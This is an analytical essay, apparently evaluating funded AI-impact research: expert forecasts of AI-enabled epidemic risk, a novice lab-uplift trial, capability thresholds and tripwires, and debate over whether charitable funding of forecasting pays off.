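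The fivefold figure compares two group medians, and the typical expert may have predicted a smaller rise. For example, if three experts predict rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.45%, and from 1% to 2%, the group median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the median individual rise is only twofold.

The baseline has the opposite effect. It already includes the futures in which the test result occurs, so comparing against it understates the difference the result makes. If a single forecaster held both median views and gave the result a 10% chance, her forecast without it would have to be (0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) / 0.9, or 0.17%. The risk with the result would then be nine times the risk without it. She couldn't consistently give the result more than a 20% chance, because the risk from those futures alone would then exceed her overall 0.3%.

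It is also odd that the experts' forecast rose slightly more if AI scored high on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They may have thought that a high-scoring model would also help skilled people do worse things. With only 46 experts, the difference may also be noise. Either way, the numbers are too rough to rank the capabilities by danger.

With two safeguards in place, the forecast fell by 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added, or almost 90%. Companies would keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The first measure would do little about a capable model with public weights, because a company can't restore the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

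### What happened when the condition came true

Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that it had matched the best team by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological risks.

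This is probably another case of experts underestimating AI, but participants had to guess both how fast AI would improve and how well a team of virologists would do. Someone who expected the best team to score much higher than it did could have been right about AI and still wrong about the date.

According to the experts' own conditional forecast, the risk should now have been about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that people didn't reason this way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey, which began after August 2025 and included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

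The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The second group may not have known about o3's result, or may have expected companies and governments to respond to it. But a fivefold increase should have shown up in the new baseline, and it didn't. People may give a large conditional forecast while a capability seems remote, then find reasons to discount the test once a model passes it.

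The second survey also asked about a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which tested whether AI helps novices with biological laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks, some with only the internet and the others with several LLMs from mid-2025 as well. The forecasters predicted how many would complete the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
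|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. With so few, the trial can't rule out that AI raised the success rate by six or seven percentage points, which would double it. But the results make the typical forecast of a 15-point rise look much too high.

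Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the written virology test but overestimated how much it would help novices, so they don't always underestimate AI. The results for the Boston consultants and the managers in Merali's trial had shown a similar gap between a model's knowledge and what its users achieve. The novice trial is much closer to one of Karnofsky's limit evals than the virology test is, so its result should count for more in judging the danger from novices. It shows little about how much AI would help trained biologists.

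Three months later, 65 of the forecasters took the survey again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it, which raised their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%. It seems reasonable that the risk rises by less than the fivefold difference in success rates, since laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles to causing an epidemic.

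### Conditional answers and causes

A conditional forecast doesn't require the AI capability to cause the extra danger, although the institute's phrase "could increase the risk" suggests that it does. If a model passes a difficult virology test years early, AI is probably improving quickly in other ways too, and governments have had less time to prepare. Some of the fivefold rise may come from these other conditions, and blocking the model's answers about virology wouldn't remove that part.

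The problem is greater when the condition is a whole scenario. In the ninth wave of its expert panel, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
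|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute wrote that such scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. That description is fair, because slow and rapid worlds may also differ in investment, politics and international rivalry. Slowing AI down by law would therefore not necessarily move the world from the forecast for rapid progress to the one for slow progress.

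Abaluck, an economist, accepts that policymakers would ideally want forecasts of what each intervention would do. But those answers would depend heavily on the details of the policy, so he thinks conditional forecasts are more useful for showing that some action is needed. This is a good defence of using them as warnings, since a condition can indicate higher risk without causing it. The study's questions about safeguards come closer to what policymakers need, but a world that requires screening probably also takes biosecurity seriously in other ways, so screening may not account for all of the difference in forecast risk.

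### Scoring forecasts of rare harms

The panel can score its benchmark forecasts within a few years, but scoring forecasts of catastrophes is almost impossible. If 2028 passes without an epidemic of the specified kind, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and one of 1.5% gets 0.000225, yet the forecaster who said 1.5% may still have been right. The evidence would favour a constant annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one only after about 190 years without an epidemic.

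Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the scenarios will happen. If AI progress is slow, nobody will learn whether the forecasts for the rapid scenario were accurate.

Forecasters also disagree by much more than the size of the effect they are estimating. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, but people also tend to move towards the group when they see its answers.

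One remedy is to test forecasters on related events that happen more often. Abaluck suggests security incidents, persuasion tests and the scores of unreleased models. The trial was a test of this kind, and the 15 people who best predicted its results put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone else. Parry and colleagues are right to treat this difference as small, because the group had only 15 people and the cut-off was arbitrary. The panel also forecasts a less extreme harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave it 70%, so this forecast may eventually provide a real test. Doing well on smaller events still wouldn't prove that someone can judge the largest ones.

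### When the alarm comes too late

AI had already passed the virology threshold by the time the institute published its study in July 2025. A government that planned its safeguards around the experts' dates would have been at least five years late.

Abaluck raises the same objection to tripwires in general, since a test may reveal a dangerous ability only after the dangerous change has happened. He proposes that regulators act on the forecast probability of a disaster instead. AI systems with access to each company's code and research notes would update the forecasts continuously, and regulators could pause development when the probability was too high and let it resume when the probability fell. But the virology forecasts were late too, so using forecasts instead of tests would not have helped there. Abaluck argues that inside information would improve the forecasts, which is plausible,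 and he wants regulators to check this before relying on the system.

An easier response is to set a lower threshold, at a result models should reach well before they are dangerous. This gives people time to prepare but causes more false alarms. The virology test may have worked this way by accident, since models passed it while novices in the laboratory were still getting no measurable help from them.

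The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

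### Did anyone set a threshold with these forecasts?

No company or government has published a capability threshold that can be traced to the two grants or the epidemic study. Karnofsky notes that most of the early company thresholds appeared between late 2023 and mid-2024, before the tripwire project began, and that the companies didn't explain how they had chosen them. The institute's leaders say its forecasts have since informed AI companies' safety policies, but that they can't share most of the details because of confidentiality. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it or tell whether any threshold changed as a result.

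The work has influenced research on thresholds. The institute helped run a forecasting survey for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which converts test results into estimates of risk. Righetti combines expert judgment with historical cases and the frequency of comparable events, so a reader who doubts the final number can see which assumption to dispute. This is much harder with only a median.

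But the numbers still don't fit easily into a safety rule. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common misuse thresholds based on expected harm, and lists experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage as a key missing input for biological risk. The epidemic study gives only one multiplier for the whole process. Its medians do allow a crude calculation of expected harm, in which raising the annual chance of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

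Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a regulator allowed an annual epidemic risk of 0.5%, AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus would exceed the limit, because the experts forecast a risk of 1.25%. Having both safeguards in place would lower the forecast to 0.4%, which is acceptable under that limit but not under a limit of 0.35%.

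## How the findings were used

Nearly all the documented use of the seven projects' findings is by other researchers and writers. Merali's trials and the expert panel are the easier ones to follow, because other writers cite them by name. A citation is weak evidence of influence, since the writer may have read only the abstract. No government, company or funder seems to have publicly named a result from any of the projects as a reason for doing something. Outsiders also can't trace any capability threshold to the red-line and tripwire projects.

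### Few citations for the trials

The economics index IDEAS lists one paper that cites Merali's translation trial. That paper, published by Maximilian Schaefer in 2025, is about when extra data keeps improving predictions without diminishing returns, so it probably has little to do with the national productivity estimate. The index is incomplete, since it omits Merali's second paper, which cites the first. Even so, economists don't seem to have adopted the 6.9% figure, and no official economic forecast is known to use it.

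Merali posted the second paper on 24 December 2025, and in January Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI productivity improvements* (2026) accurately reproduced the abstract, including the estimate that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% in a decade. But that estimate depends on the mix-up of units in Merali's calculation, and correcting it gives about 7%. The correction lowers annual growth from about 1.8% to about 0.7%, which would make a large difference to projections of tax revenue. The word "claims" in the blog's title may be a mild warning, but readers cannot spot the error from the abstract.

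In their 2026 paper on human uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much access to AI changes people's performance, Paskov and colleagues cite neither of Merali's trials, although both fit their definition. To find people to interview, they searched Google Scholar for studies from January 2023 to June 2025 and found 106 articles, ten of which met their criteria. The translation trial came out within those dates but isn't among the ten.

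The search terms may explain the omission. An article had to contain either "human uplift" or "randomized controlled trial", along with a phrase such as "access to ChatGPT". Merali calls the trial a "preregistered online experiment" in the abstract. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that their terms miss relevant studies, so the omission is probably weak evidence of what they thought of the trial.

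Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that an uplift study can't simply be repeated when a new model comes out, because the researchers would have to recruit new participants. Paskov and colleagues conclude that direct comparison between models is often infeasible. Merali's design addresses this problem. Merali compared thirteen models at once, twice, and the participants' pay can't have come to much more than $20,000 in total. The weakness was that each model had few users, enough to look for a trend but not to say whether one model helps more than another. A discussion of that trade-off would have been useful to the people planning the next trials.

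Paskov and colleagues do cite another study that Open Philanthropy probably paid for. In a 2025 discussion paper from the Institute for Replication, Abel Brodeur and colleagues compared how well human teams, teams with AI and teams led by AI checked published social science. The study closely matches Open Philanthropy's $174,112 grant to the institute for "replication games", which may or may not have come from the impacts call. Paskov and colleagues mention the study only briefly, as one of several that show how many fields such experiments have covered.

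### The panel in a review of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues at RAND, the American policy research organisation, cite the expert panel for two results in their 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

One claim is that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This matches the panel's results, but it appears under the heading of AGI timelines, and it doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting AGI by any particular date.

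The other result is about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues write that a quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%. These figures are evidently quartiles, so the wording should be "at least 81%" and "at most 30%". The error is small, and they are right that experts who had seen the same background material disagreed widely about a fairly specific question.

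LLMs wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review between October and December 2025. The researchers then checked it, corrected false citations and added recent work. The panel's first results came out on 10 November, almost certainly too late to be in the models' training data, so a person probably chose to include the panel. That makes the citation somewhat better evidence of interest than it would be if LLMs had written the whole review.

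None of RAND's recommendations depends on a number from the panel. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts arguably made fuller use of the panel, because it compared the panellists' predictions with what happened. He could do this only because the institute had recorded precise questions and answers in advance. So far the panel has been more useful for showing what experts believed than for predicting what would happen.

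### What the institute says about governments and the press

The fullest public account of who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's work is *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post by its chief executive, Josh Rosenberg. He writes that major reports for policymakers cite the institute prominently, including the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by RAND. He also mentions *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and Bloomberg.

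The RAND citation is easy to confirm. For the others, Rosenberg doesn't say which of the institute's studies they cite, and the institute has done much more than the panel. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, before the panel began its first survey, so any citation in it must be to other work, perhaps the 2022 tournament. The second edition came out in February 2026, late enough to include the panel's first results.

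Rosenberg also says the institute has presented to, or is in conversation with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science and technology department. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials. Some of their interest came from the institute's ForecastBench results, which suggested that AI might soon catch up with the best human forecasters.

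A presentation is weak evidence of use, since officials attend many. But the budget office is a natural audience for a panel that forecasts employment and the spread of AI, and an analyst there could well use such a forecast without citing it. Rosenberg says that, because of confidentiality, the institute has mainly shown its case studies to its funders and asked them to judge. The funders may therefore have better evidence than anyone else, though they have some interest in concluding that they spent the money well.

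### What the funder did next

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not appear to have published an assessment of what it learned from the impacts call. The RAND review discusses Cotra's best-known forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but these date from 2020 and 2022, before the call.

The clearest case of the institute's forecasts affecting a grantmaking decision also came before the call. According to Rosenberg, the 2022 tournament partly inspired the benchmarks call by suggesting that existing benchmarks would soon be too easy and couldn't settle the dispute about AI's impact. He says the institute was told that this had played a role, and the benchmarks call cites the tournament. The forecast's influence on a $25 million programme is therefore documented, but it helps explain why the funder sought evidence in 2023, not what resulted from the evidence it found.

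Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes two further grants from February 2025, together worth $10,080,000 over three years. This is about five and a half times the total of the seven traceable grants from the impacts call. The stated purpose was to advance the science of forecasting and make it more relevant to important policy decisions. The description mentions the funder's support from December 2022 but not the panel or the call.

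The panel's findings can't have been the reason for the award, because the panel's first survey began in June 2025, four months after the award was made. The reason could have been the institute's earlier work or its plans.

The funder, Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for AI systems that make or support forecasts, with a budget of $8 million to $10 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals, but expected to support fewer than planned.

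Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive since 30 March 2026 and gives no reason. The closure could reflect disappointment with forecasting, a wish to judge forecasting projects against other work on AI, or just a reorganisation. The funder still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI risks fund, so it is unlikely to have given up on forecasting entirely. The institute's three-year support was a forecasting grant and should run until about early 2028. To replace it, the institute will probably have to compete with AI safety research for the same money.

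Similarly, the grantmaker EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund and lists forecasting among the fields that support its main priorities, AI safety and governance.

### The 2026 call on global health

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a call on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. This call came from its work on health and poverty, whereas the 2023 calls came from its work on AI risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* lists an expected budget of $10 million to $30 million and an application deadline of 21 August.

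| | Impacts call, 2023 | Global health call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out what LLM systems do in the world and what they will do next | Prepare health and development work for a world that AI has transformed |
| Size | About $2 million awarded | $10–30 million expected |
| Preferred work | Trials, surveys, interviews, collected cases, forecasts, overviews | Policy research, new organisations, pilot projects, training and recruiting people |
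| Regional focus | None stated | Mainly low- and middle-income countries |

The new call's planned spending is five to fifteen times what the funder had spent on the impacts call. The two 2023 calls together awarded $27 million for measuring AI, about as much as the new call may award for preparing for AI in poorer countries.

Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, bases the call on several scenarios. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, so that approving and distributing new treatments becomes the bottleneck. It might speed up drug design but not clinical trials, which take years to set up in poor countries. It might produce explosive growth and make ending poverty technically possible, without any guarantee that the gains will be shared. It might also take over the remote services that poorer countries hoped to export, just as large numbers of young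 people there enter the workforce.

Mousa doesn't say how likely each scenario is and doesn't expect applicants to find out. This is a big change from 2023, when the funder reasoned that policy depended on near-term impacts that experts disagreed about, so someone should measure them. In the new call, Mousa accepts that disagreement and asks what would be worth doing anyway. For example, a better system for running clinical trials in East Africa would be useful if AI produces a huge number of candidate drugs, and still fairly useful if it doesn't.

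The preferred methods have changed as well. Mousa would rather get people working on important parts of the problem than pay for research projects specified in advance. Research proposals need a clear path to practical effects, ideally by informing a specific person's decision that would do real damage if it went wrong. Merali's trials and the database of LLM uses would have had trouble meeting that standard because they were meant for anyone interested. The panel might have done slightly better because its questions were meant for policymakers.

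The 2023 and 2026 calls both funded work on the consequences of AI rather than its development. The 2023 calls excluded projects to build more capable agents, and Arizona State University tells its staff that the 2026 call isn't for developing AI tools for health.

None of the stated reasons for the 2026 call is connected to the results of the 2023 call. Staff probably considered what they had learned from three years of their own grants, but the scenarios were familiar long before those grants, and explosive growth is far greater than anything Merali estimated.

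### Is forecasting worth the money?

Soon after the Forecasting Fund closed, a forecaster once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued that charitable funders should stop paying for forecasting altogether. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) estimates that donors connected to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on it. The critic argues that forecasters should be able to point to results from that money, as animal campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens outside cages and the Against Malaria Foundation to about 200,000 lives saved. According to the critic, forecasters say that they improve decisions but rarely name a decision they improved.

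The critic argues that forecasting, like the blockchain, is a tool without a problem to solve, and that it survives because it is fun. People who enjoy being right when others are wrong can spend an evening moving a prediction market from 57% to 53% and feel they have improved the world's understanding. If forecasts were valuable, the critic says, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but much of the money has gone to platforms and software.

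This fits prediction sites much better than it fits the panel, which pays selected experts to answer set questions. Rosenberg makes the same distinction. Markets offer little incentive to forecast events that are decades away or very unlikely, and traders who explain their reasoning give away their advantage. Markets also don't usually attract the economists and computer scientists whom officials want to cite. He thinks it is fairer to compare the panel to think tanks or Our World in Data, which publishes statistics for everyone and would also find it hard to name the decisions it changed.

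That comparison is reasonable, but it both changes and lowers the standard of proof. One commenter replied that the defence of forecasting has little substance without its arguments about AI, so funders should judge the institute as an AI safety project, against the other projects they could fund in that field. Rosenberg broadly agreed, and suggested that funders should include work on measuring AI because it helps the other projects choose what to do.

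Another objection is that influence can be harmful. Rosenberg says the institute succeeded in influencing AI companies' policies for scaling up their models. A commenter on Rosenberg's post thought those policies were poor, and that superforecasters, who considered human extinction from AI very unlikely in the 2022 tournament, might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had been about biological and cyber risks, where experts and superforecasters mostly agree. But the two groups can agree and still be wrong, as when both predicted that AI would match virologists on a test years later than it did.

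A commenter involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested a way to put numbers on the dispute. For each organisation that uses forecasts, estimate how much of its spending they inform and how much better they make that spending:

benefit = total spending × share informed by forecasts × improvement in that share

If forecasting cost $100 million and made the money it informed 5% more effective, it would break even after informing $2 billion of spending. At 1%, it would have to inform $10 billion. The commenter was confident that the organisations interested in forecasts spend over $100 billion a year between them, so either amount is conceivable. But she also expected that the vast majority of them would do nothing substantive with the forecasts, and she knew of no completed randomized trial of whether forecasts improve decisions.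 The critic distrusts all arguments that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge sum. There is some reason for this, because nobody can tell 1% from 0.1% by intuition, and the break-even amount depends on which is right.

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues give a different reason why forecasts go unused: an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change it. They recommend conditional questions about what would happen under different choices. Open Philanthropy had also said in 2023 that it wanted questions of this kind. Rosenberg agrees that these are often the most helpful forecasts, and says that fitting them to decision-makers' needs is one of the field's unsolved problems.

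RAND also has good reasons not to build a policy around one date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. A new survey or a different wording would have forced a government that had planned around any one of these dates to start again. Sarma and colleagues prefer to treat forecasts as scenarios, the way military planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely, and to agree in advance on what would prompt a change of plan. One of their examples is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks.

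They also relate the evidence a policy needs to when it must take effect. Governments can adjust training and unemployment support once they see jobs disappearing, so they don't need a very accurate employment forecast. Safety measures may have to be in place before a dangerous model is released, so even a rough forecast is more useful there. This seems like the best argument for continuing to fund some forecasting, but it applies more to questions about specific dangers and safeguards than to general ones about how transformative AI will be.

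Rosenberg, who works in forecasting, has been underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. He would much rather be able to tell policymakers whom to trust. He was surprised by how few of the experts expect the transformative effects that AI company leaders talk about, which makes it hard to test the two views against each other. He expects AI to make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper, so that an official could ask exactly the right question and attach confidential documents. If he is right, whether anyone acts on forecasts will soon matter much more than their cost.

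Coefficient Giving is well placed to test whether the panel's forecasts change its grant decisions, because its grantmakers already record probabilities for how their grants will turn out. They could also record which grants they intend to make before seeing a relevant forecast, and which they decide to make afterwards. If the two lists rarely differ, the critic is right, at least about this funder, that forecasts have little effect on decisions.
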